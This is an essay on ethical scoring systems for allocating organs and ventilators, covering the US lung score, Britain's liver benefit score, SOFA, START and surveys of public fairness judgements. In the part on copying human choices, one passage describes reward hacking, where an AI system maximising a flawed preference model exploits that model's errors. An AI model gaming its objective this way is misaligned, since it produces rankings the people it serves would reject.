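RT Magazine, a trade publication for respiratory therapists, reports research in which patients had a lower risk of dying or becoming too ill for surgery under the new score. The most urgent 5 per cent were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system in use before 2017. The new score can't account for all of that improvement, because the 250-mile circle had already replaced smaller local areas in 2017. *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent* cites early national studies that suggest access also improved for some groups the old system had disadvantaged, including people who need more than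 one organ.

A score can help the patients it ranks highly only if hospitals and organ procurement organizations follow the list. In October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence, which coincided with the new system. One suspected reason was that a list mixing patients from many distant hospitals takes longer to work through. On 20 November the OPTN board ordered an emergency change that raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 per cent and reduced the other weights in proportion. The change took effect on 7 May 2026.

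Comparing only the weights understates how much changed, because the board also replaced the curves that convert miles into points. For example, two patients might differ only in urgency and distance from the donor, with one 50 miles away and the other 900.

| | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Points the distant patient loses for distance | 2.4 | 9.45 |
| Forecast without a transplant at which the distant patient overtakes, if the nearby patient's is 330 days | 218 days | 93 days |

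The weight rose by half, but the penalty for those 850 miles almost quadrupled. Anyone who read only the published weights would miss this.

Patient groups objected in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026). They argued that the board appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of its own lung committee, and that the problem of lungs being allocated out of sequence had largely resolved itself. The correlation between this problem and the new score is also weak evidence that the score caused it, since HRSA's *Modernization in Action* acknowledges that out-of-sequence allocation affects every type of organ, including those still allocated by class.

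The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. The board announced a public consultation in May 2026 (OPTN, 2026). In June, a board member asked for figures on out-of-sequence allocation by organ, which would help in judging the change. Staff were still building the reports, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2026).

Kidneys and livers were supposed to follow lungs into continuous distribution, a general framework that the OPTN board had approved in 2018, as *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* recounts. But in 2025 HRSA told the OPTN to pause all new work on it until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA (2025) expected the work to resume eventually and asked for detailed plans first. The pause was still in place when HRSA published *A Year in Review* (2026), and HRSA announced no restart in its August update (2026). American kidneys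 and livers therefore still go through ordered classes. Kidney patients earn a point for each year of waiting, but the points only affect their rank within their class.

### A British score for livers

The American lung score adds points for urgency to points for survival after surgery. Britain's transplant benefit score for livers instead subtracts one forecast from another. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the British score in March 2018 for adults on the non-urgent list. Patients with sudden liver failure, who may die within days, are in a higher class and come first.

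For the others, a computer uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor to forecast how many of the next 1,826 days, or five years, the patient would live with this liver and without it. The score is the difference. Here is an invented example in which all the forecasts are correct:

| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days with a transplant | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Expected days without one | 1,000 | 700 |
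| Score | 700 | 900 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 25 | 12 |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain twice as many years. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that younger adults were struggling to score highly enough to be offered a liver. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues traced the problem to the five-year limit. Most recipients live at least that long, so their predicted survival with a transplant is close to the maximum, and the score depends mainly on how soon they would die without one. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, so they score lower.

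In *The Lancet* in 2023, Attia and colleagues showed that the model could predict longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise similar patient without cancer. These medically implausible predictions lowered the scores of patients with cancer by understating how much a transplant would help them.

The cancer forecast is factually wrong, and statisticians can use patient records to find and correct the error without deciding how much a year of life is worth. Even if every forecast were perfect, people could still dispute the five-year limit, because it gives no value to survival after the fifth year. Someone who wants to prevent deaths in the near term may accept that, but someone who wants to save as many life-years as possible will not.

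The two kinds of fault are sometimes hard to separate. Forecasts over twenty years would be less reliable than forecasts over five, so a designer might choose the shorter period for accuracy and disadvantage young people without meaning to. The American lung committee could extend its forecasts because it had the data to do so.

NHS Blood and Transplant has defended its scheme by pointing to a fall in deaths on the waiting list. This is a good reason to prefer the score to the earlier system, in which each transplant centre chose among its own patients. But total deaths could fall even if the score underrated cancer patients and the young, so the fall doesn't show that either criticism is wrong.

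### Scores for ventilators

Pandemic planners needed a score that doctors could calculate at the bedside. Many American plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores the failure of each of six systems from 0 to 4: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. The worst possible total is 24.

Under a widely copied policy that the University of Pittsburgh published in 2020, hospitals convert a patient's SOFA score into 1 to 4 points. They add 2 points for a serious long-term illness, or 4 if the patient will probably die of it within a year. Patients with lower totals get priority.

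| Total | Priority class |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Highest |
| 4 or 5 | Intermediate |
| 6 to 8 | Lowest |

If there aren't enough ventilators for everyone in a class, younger age groups come first, and a lottery settles any remaining ties. New York's 2015 guidelines excluded some patients at the start, such as those whose cardiac arrest had not responded to treatment, and sorted the rest into classes by SOFA score. A lottery decided between adults in the same class. Doctors would reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours and could withdraw the ventilator from someone who was not improving.

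Wide classes give the tie-breaker more influence. In Pittsburgh's highest class, a 45-year-old with 3 points ties with a 65-year-old with 1 point and gets the ventilator because of age, although the older patient has the better SOFA score. Narrower classes would prevent this, but they make sense only if the score reliably distinguishes between patients that close together.

The SOFA organ-failure score often can't distinguish patients who will survive from those who will die. In 2021 Raschke and colleagues tested it on 675 people with Covid-19 who needed ventilators. When one patient who died and one who survived were picked at random, SOFA gave the worse score to the one who died about 59 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and age alone achieved 66. This is partly because everyone in the study had failing lungs, so their SOFA scores varied less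 than they would in a general intensive-care unit. But a hospital short of ventilators has to choose among exactly these patients.

SOFA's errors also differed by race. Ashana and colleagues (2021) examined the records of more than 100,000 American patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure and found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death among Black patients. A triage plan based on it would therefore have given some of them too low a priority. The error shrank when the researchers left out creatinine, the blood measurement SOFA uses to assess the kidneys. Black Americans have higher rates of chronic kidney disease, so a high reading may reflect a longstanding condition rather than new organ failure.

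This is a fault in the prediction, like the one in the British cancer forecasts. Correcting it would not settle whether to compensate a group whose worse health care has lowered its chances, which is the question of values raised earlier.

### What the public considers fair in triage

*Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) surveyed 1,998 people in North America and Europe. Each participant made ten choices, each between two patients who needed the same ventilator. The patients varied at random on eight attributes. The table gives the average change in a patient's chance of being chosen, based on the five choices in which participants had to pick someone.

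| Difference between patients | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +29.9 |
| Aged 75 instead of 25 | −28.3 |
| Has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Overweight | −3 |
| Has a disability | −1 (not significant) |
| Already on the ventilator | No detectable effect |

Participants gave the most weight to survival and age, as Pittsburgh's policy does. They gave no weight to whether a patient was already receiving treatment, which departs from much expert opinion. Ethicists disagree sharply about whether doctors may take a ventilator away from one person to save another, and doing so is illegal in some European countries.

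Participants also rated the fairness of eight general rules from 1 to 6. Prioritizing patients with the best chance of survival was rated highest, averaging 5.0, while youngest first averaged 4.4 and sickest first 4.2. Sickest first seems to conflict with the highest-rated rule, but the survey's wording may have hidden the conflict. It described the sickest as those who "suffer the most", and a patient can suffer a great deal and still have a good prognosis.

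Participants gave a lottery the lowest rating, 2.4. Yet when they could leave a choice to chance, they did so for 20.3 per cent of pairs, and 61.6 per cent of participants did so at least once. These results are compatible because a lottery used as a general rule ignores every fact about the patients, whereas participants judging particular pairs could reserve it for patients who seemed evenly matched. The survey is therefore poor evidence against the lotteries in New York's and Pittsburgh's plans, which apply only when patients are still tied after medical criteria have been used.

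People who considered it fair to prioritise survival also responded much more strongly to it when choosing. The effect of an 80 rather than 20 per cent chance of survival was 31.6 points larger for them than for everyone else. Keßler and Krumpal conclude that people use decision rules to choose, but large weights on survival would produce the same result.

### Sorting the injured

Rescue workers at a train crash don't have time to take blood for a SOFA score. In the United States, they often use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which takes less than a minute per person. They ask a series of questions in order and stop as soon as an answer determines the person's priority.

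| Question | If so |
|---|---|
| Can the person walk? | Minor |
| Is the person still not breathing after someone opens the airway? | Dead or beyond help |
| Does breathing start only when someone opens the airway? | Immediate treatment |
| Is the person taking more than 30 breaths a minute? | Immediate treatment |
| Is there no pulse at the wrist? | Immediate treatment |
| Is the person unable to follow a simple instruction? | Immediate treatment |
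| None of these | Delayed treatment |

START is a heuristic in the strict sense, since a rescuer who sees someone walking doesn't go on to count breaths. It has no weights, so a strong pulse can't compensate for rapid breathing. Keßler and Krumpal list age among START's criteria, but none of the steps uses it.

START's rules sacrifice precision. Kahn and colleagues (2009) reviewed the records of 148 patients from a Californian train crash and compared their START classifications with their outcomes. START had put 66 in the right class, 79 in too urgent a class and only 3 in one that was not urgent enough. Overestimating urgency makes sense when ambulances are plentiful, because an unnecessary early trip to hospital does less harm than a missed haemorrhage. It becomes dangerous when so many people are marked for immediate treatment that the few who need it have to wait.

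Unlike a ventilator policy, START is meant to decide who needs attention first, on the assumption that most people will eventually receive care. Under START, worse vital signs usually raise a patient's priority until the patient is beyond help, while under the Pittsburgh policy more organ failure always lowers it.

### Sharing ventilators between hospitals

A government that buys new ventilators has to decide which hospitals get them before doctors can decide which patients to treat with them. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* (Palacios-González, Pugh and colleagues, 2021) considers how a low- or middle-income country should allocate ventilators to save the most lives when all its hospitals are full and its data are poor.

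They reject sending ventilators to the most crowded cities, because one machine treats one patient at a time wherever it is. They also reject a lottery as the general method, because it would ignore differences in the care hospitals can give. If two hospitals each have six intensive-care patients, but one has two nurses per shift and the other three, a seventh patient will probably do better at the second.

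Instead, Palacios-González and colleagues propose an order of rules that depends on what the government knows:

1. If there are reliable figures, favour hospitals where fewer intensive-care patients die, after allowing for how ill the patients were. Use staffing as a limit or to break ties.
2. If there are not, favour hospitals with the fewest patients per member of intensive-care staff.
3. If staffing figures are missing too, favour areas where fewer people die of the disease.
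4. If the hospitals are equal in every relevant way, draw lots.

Like an ordinary lexicographic rule, this rule moves to the next criterion when two options tie, but it also does so when information is missing. A weighted score can't be calculated until someone fills in the gaps. The American lung calculation assigns a default value to most missing test results, and for some tests the default is the least favourable value possible.

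The first rule uses a hospital's death rate as a questionable proxy for what matters, which is how much a ventilator raises the chance of survival. Suppose 60 per cent of ventilated patients survive at one hospital and 40 per cent at another, but only 30 and 5 per cent would survive without ventilators. Ventilators then save 30 lives per hundred patients at the first hospital and 35 at the second, yet the rule favours the first. The British liver score avoids this error by subtracting expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one, which requires two forecasts for every patient.

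The third rule can also reinforce existing disadvantage. Indigenous people in Mexico were 70 per cent more likely to die of Covid-19 than the rest of the population, partly because of poverty and overcrowding, so the rule would steer ventilators away from them. Palacios-González and colleagues think this may be a reason to drop the rule, and accept that more people could die overall as a result.

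### What can people manipulate?

Palacios-González and colleagues recommend a transparent lottery partly because it resists corruption. A politician can press for ventilators to go to a swing state, but can influence a public draw only by changing who is in it.

Other simple rules are easier to manipulate. A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the sickest patients, and would then receive more ventilators under the first of the four rules. Under a distance rule, patients with enough money can register at several transplant centres without falsifying anything. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* lists this practice among the limitations of American organ allocation.

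Scores rely on more facts that can be falsified. In 2012 German investigators discovered that staff at several transplant centres had manipulated records to make patients look sicker and move them up the liver list. A small lie can move a patient up a few places on a points scale. If patients are grouped into classes instead, most small lies have no effect, but one that moves a patient into a higher class can put her ahead of everyone in her old class.

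Simplicity also helps outsiders notice cheating. A bystander can check whether rescuers treated a walking man before an unconscious woman, but an auditor checking an offer of lungs needs test results, survival tables and the formulas for both patients. A list of 36 classes isn't simple either, though, and it doesn't show how much is sacrificed for each priority. The lung score's designers could calculate how many expected days a child's priority was worth, and the public could object to the number.

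## Should an allocation system copy people's judgements, their procedures or neither?

The committee behind the American lung score gave some attributes far less weight than the public wanted, so it evidently treated people's judgements as advice. There are arguments for giving those judgements either more or less authority.

| What the system should do | Argument |
|---|---|
| Make the choices people would make | People are entitled to decide who gets the kidney. A model that makes the same choices gives them what they are entitled to, however it works. |
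| Reach those choices by steps people recognise | People must be able to trust and check decisions about life and death. They can do so only if they recognise the reasoning. |
| Make the choices people would make if they were informed, clear-headed and unbiased | People themselves reject judgements that rest on ignorance, confusion or bias. Researchers can predict what people would choose without them. |
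| Take its principles from somewhere else | Letting one person die to save another needs a justification. The fact that many people prefer it isn't one. |

### Copying the choices

Some participants in the debate about self-driving cars support copying people's choices. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* describes their view that the Moral Machine's combined answers should determine how manufacturers program cars to behave in accidents.

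The models seem accurate enough for kidneys, since weights fitted to one person's answers predict about nine in ten of that person's other answers. But survey participants compare pairs of fairly ordinary patients, while a hospital ranks a long list and gives the kidney to the patient at the top. Suppose a volunteer gives patients 0.1 points for each life-year gained and 0.9 points for having any dependents, regardless of how many. A model that gives 0.1 points per life-year and 0.6 per dependent would predict about 91 per cent of her choices in a survey where patients gain between 5 and 25 years and have zero, one or two dependents, with every combination equally likely.

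Now a patient joins the list who has six dependents and would gain only 5 years. The model gives this patient 4.1 points, above the maximum of 3.7 for patients in the survey, and ranks the patient first. The volunteer would rank the patient below every parent who would gain more than 5 years. Cousins and colleagues raise this kind of worry about AI systems in general. A system that searches for the highest score under a faulty model of people's preferences may find the cases where the model is most wrong, a failure that AI researchers call reward hacking.

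### The answer depends on the question

The argument also depends on people having a stable choice to copy. *Should you save the more useful?* (Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen, 2020) reports eight experiments, with 2,310 participants, on whether people would give priority in a rescue to those who may contribute more to society, such as a doctor over an unemployed person. Participants generally rejected a rule giving such priority, but were more willing to support a single decision to save the doctor. The difference remained even when the rule covered only cases identical to the single one. It shrank when participants judged the rule and the decision together.

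A pairwise survey collects single decisions, but an allocation system applies a rule, so a model could predict every answer in the survey and still produce a policy that the respondents would reject. The experiments in *Should you save the more useful?* can't show whether the system should copy people's single decisions or their judgement of the rule. People may reject the rule because they foresee its bad effects, which would be a reason to trust that judgement more, or because they dislike making hard trade-offs before they have to.

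Even decisions with legal force can depend mostly on how officials ask the question. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, compares countries where people must sign up to be organ donors with countries where they are donors unless they object. About 28 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Germans had signed up, while 99.9 per cent of the French and Austrians were potential donors. In an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, Americans imagined moving to a new state and could confirm or change their donor status without any effort. More than 80 per cent ended up as donors when that was the default, and only half as many when it wasn't. A system that learned from these choices would give opposite answers about whether most people want to donate, depending on which group it learned from.

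An AI system may influence the judgements it is supposed to copy. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told people that an AI had assessed their values, when the assessment was random. The participants then chose between two kidney patients, one with more life-years to gain and the other with more dependents. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the patient who would gain more years 56 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent among people who received no assessment.

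This is weak evidence. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), even though the researchers tested only for a shift in the expected direction, which makes the standard easier to meet. Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no clear effect. Neither message had a clear effect in an earlier experiment, where 91 people heard the assessment after making ten choices and had perhaps already settled on a rule. In a poster about the research, Chan and colleagues report that the effect was stronger when the assessment supposedly came from "expert psychologists", so people may respond to any confident description of themselves.

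If the effect is real, it is a problem for systems designed to be understandable. A doctor who reads in a model's output that they put life expectancy first could start giving it more weight than before, and their later decisions would then seem to confirm the description.

### Copying the steps

Keswani and colleagues asked their twenty interviewees about using AI to help allocate kidneys. Thirteen thought it could be useful, but seventeen wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One interviewee looked forward to letting the computer do "the cold math" to avoid feeling guilty. Another worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might therefore rank patients differently.

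Keswani and colleagues take this last worry as support for modelling how people decide. But the interviewee was at least partly worried about the ranking, so a system that reliably produced the same ranking by other means might have satisfied them. Trust is also a doubtful goal in itself, since people may trust a system because it shares their mistakes.

To check a decision, people must be able to follow its steps, even if they wouldn't use those steps themselves. People don't rank lung patients by working out an exponential formula in their heads, but anyone with the published formula and the patient's data can check the result. A neural network is much harder to check. Software can generate an explanation afterwards, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that this will build much trust, because the network processes information so differently from a person. The same doubt applies to the language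 models that Zhu and colleagues trained in 2026 to explain people's choices.

The need for checking therefore supports transparency more than imitation. A better argument for imitation is that knowing a person's procedure helps most with cases unlike those in the survey. For example, a system using the volunteer's rule of counting dependents only as "any" or "none" would have ranked the patient with six dependents correctly, even though nobody had asked her about a family that large.

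Most AI systems that learn from human preferences reduce them to a single number to maximise, and both of these 2025 papers explore richer alternatives. Keswani and colleagues suggest applying a person's rules first and using a weighted score only when the rules don't decide the case. They also recommend a separate model for each person, because people's procedures differ so much. Separate models could work for software that advises one surgeon, but a waiting list needs a single order for everybody.

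Cousins and colleagues offer their axioms partly as a description of how people choose and partly as a standard for choosing well. They point out that people can understand a simple axiom more easily than a complex model. A hospital could, for example, ask the public whether the order in which a doctor reads two patients' files should affect who gets a kidney. Nearly everyone would presumably say no, including people whose own choices depend on the order. A system that ignored the order, as the axiom requires, would follow the standard these people endorse rather than the procedure they use.

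### Correcting the judgements

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want to extend that idea to most common errors of moral judgement. They begin with a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the files and presumably liked some patients more than others. A model trained on hundreds of his calmer decisions could predict what he would choose if he were informed, rational and impartial. If the prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to reconsider, but he would still make the decision.

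Their precedent is Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. One can test such a claim by informing some people and seeing whether they change their minds. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose similar experiments for kidneys:

- To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers give participants no information, some or a lot, and compare their choices.
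- To measure confusion, they describe each patient with three, six or nine attributes and look for weights that change with the number.
- To reduce bias, they hide attributes such as race that participants themselves say should not count. They then compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients get the kidney, in case another attribute is standing in for race.

They don't expect the result to be a simple set of weights. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, for instance, but not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. They treat the corrected judgement as evidence of what is right, not proof, much as one might treat the opinion of a well-informed and impartial friend.

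Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that each person decides what counts as an error. Most people criticise others for judging out of ignorance, anger or favouritism, so correcting their own judgements for these influences holds them to standards they accept.

This works well for plain factual mistakes but less well for emotion. Some of the kidney interviewees hoped that a computer would be more objective than they were, while others thought a decision without empathy would be frightening. Removing the influence of sympathy would correct the first group's judgements but distort the second's. Information can be as contentious as emotion. A committee that sees a photograph of a patient's children learns something true about what is at stake, but such photographs also sway people unfairly.

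### When is a shortcut a mistake?

A system that corrects people's judgements must also distinguish their sensible shortcuts from their mistakes. Gigerenzer argues that relying on heuristics can produce better results than trying to find the best option. He calls this reliance "satisficing", a term Herbert Simon introduced, and thinks that treating every shortcut as a failed attempt at a full calculation misrepresents moral behaviour.

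His argument depends on a distinction between small worlds, where people know every option, consequence and probability, and large worlds, where they don't. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement money equally. Researchers who compared the two methods found that equal division did better, even though the optimising method used ten years of data. Equal division requires no estimates, so it avoids estimation errors. With 50 investments, the optimising method would have needed about 500 years of data to outperform it.

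Gigerenzer argues that even if a full calculation is the ideal, getting as close to it as we can may not improve our decisions. He draws on a result from economics called the theory of the second best. If we can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting more of the others may leave us worse off. For example, suppose one patient would live 30 years with a transplant and 20 without, while another would live 20 years with it and 2 without. The second patient gains more, by 18 years to 10. A hospital that can forecast survival with a transplant, but not without one, will choose the first patient every time, while a hospital that tosses a coin will be right half the time.

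This is a good defence of shortcuts as a means to an agreed goal. If the goal is to save life-years, researchers can test whether going by age saves more than a complicated forecast. But Gigerenzer says explicitly that his theory doesn't establish what our moral goals should be. It can't settle whether a patient with five dependents has a stronger claim than a patient with one, so it neither supports nor undermines the interviewees who treated them alike.

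The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) is more suspicious of moral heuristics. He argues that they are everywhere and usually work, but lead to moral errors when people apply them where the reason for them no longer holds. In one of his examples, an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, people chose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first had a 2 per cent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although it was nearly twice as dangerous. Refusing to reward a betrayal of trust makes sense with babysitters and security guards, but not with airbags, which can't betray anyone.

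Gigerenzer could accept this example, since he also holds that heuristics are good or bad only in relation to an environment. The harder issue is how to recognise an error. Sunstein thinks we can do so without taking a contentious moral view. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objects that Sunstein has a theory of people's errors but not of the competence they fall short of. In the same way, we need to know something about a speaker's grammar before we can call a sentence a slip of the tongue.

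Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the same comparison with language, and their approach suggests a reply to Mikhail, that we should look for the grammar in the person's own standards. When no airbag was involved, people preferred a 1.01 per cent risk to a 2 per cent risk, so they care about the total risk. A buyer who changes her mind when she sees the totals was mistaken by her own standards. But if she still insists that being killed by a safety device is a worse way to die, it is hard to say what her mistake is.

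The same approach can sort some of the shortcuts people use for kidneys.

| Shortcut | Sign that it is a mistake by the person's own standards |
|---|---|
| Using age to judge prognosis | She changes her choice when she learns each patient's life expectancy |
| Counting dependents as "any" or "none" | She abandons the rule when she compares a parent of one with a parent of five |
| Ignoring several of the attributes | She uses them when the description is shorter |

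The last sign is the least reliable. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to distinguish confusion from a considered view that an attribute matters less in some contexts than in others.

### People who still disagree

Informed and careful people can still want different things. Suppose a hospital has accurate models of three volunteers who are split like the three Moral Machine visitors discussed earlier. One favours patient X by 3 points, and the other two favour patient Y by 1 point each.

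| Method of combining them | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the scores | X wins by (3 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33 points |
| Count votes | Y wins by two to one |
| Average the probabilities from the logistic choice rule | Y wins by 50.3 to 49.7 per cent |

Fitted scores reflect how consistently people answer, not how much they care about the decision. Averaging them would be reasonable if the first volunteer cared three times as much as each of the others, but the scores don't show that. When someone follows a lexicographic rule without exception, larger weights always fit their answers better, so the estimates grow until they reach the software's limit. Averaging can therefore give the most influence to the people least willing to compromise.

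Counting votes avoids this problem but ignores real differences in how much people care. With three patients, it can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as happened with the choices of the volunteer with three moods. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that it isn't clear which method of combining people's models is best for their purposes.

Procedures are even harder to average than scores because there is no obvious midpoint between "life-years first" and "count the advantages". Keswani and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. The members could then settle on one procedure for everyone, possibly one that none of them had started with.

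### Do preferences have any authority?

Some critics think this effort starts from the wrong question. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the Moral Machine asks what one driver should do in one emergency, although "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". If every car saved children instead of elderly people, Jaques argues, children could safely run around a supermarket car park, but it would be so dangerous for elderly people that they would have to stay away. A rule that protects pedestrians only when they cross legally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. Thinking about policies also suggests other solutions, such as guardrails and better crossings.

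The car park example is exaggerated, because cars rarely have to choose whom to hit, but hospitals routinely choose between kidney patients. A volunteer who very slightly favours parents might see each choice as a small kindness, but a system that always chose the patient she scored higher would put parents first whenever patients were otherwise alike.

This objection is a reason not to ask people only about single cases. They could still be asked about policies and shown the consequences, and Caviola and colleagues have found that people judge rules differently from single cases.

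Other critics deny that better questions would help. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) argues that citizens' agreement does not create a "moral license" to program cars accordingly. Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, considers the Moral Machine essentially a market survey about whether the public will accept a dangerous technology. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that it is a mistake to use such dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm acts ethically. Jaques adds that democracies don't let majorities decide everything, citing the American constitution's protections for minorities.

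The Moral Machine team claims much less than these critics say it does. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the team wants surveys to inform policymakers about their constituents' views, and denies that whatever is popular is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the public has a stronger claim to influence, because people who pay for public hospitals have some right to see their values represented, and experts often have different values from the community they serve.

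The critics are right that a preference isn't justified just because people hold it. If most respondents wanted to favour one race, a hospital should ignore them. But someone still has to make the trade-offs that medical knowledge can't settle, such as how much priority to give a child. If the public has no say, a committee will make them according to its own preferences. It seems more defensible to set limits that no survey can override and let people's considered judgements guide the trade-offs within them. Freedman and colleagues did something similar when they used survey answers only to break ties, although they chose that limit themselves.
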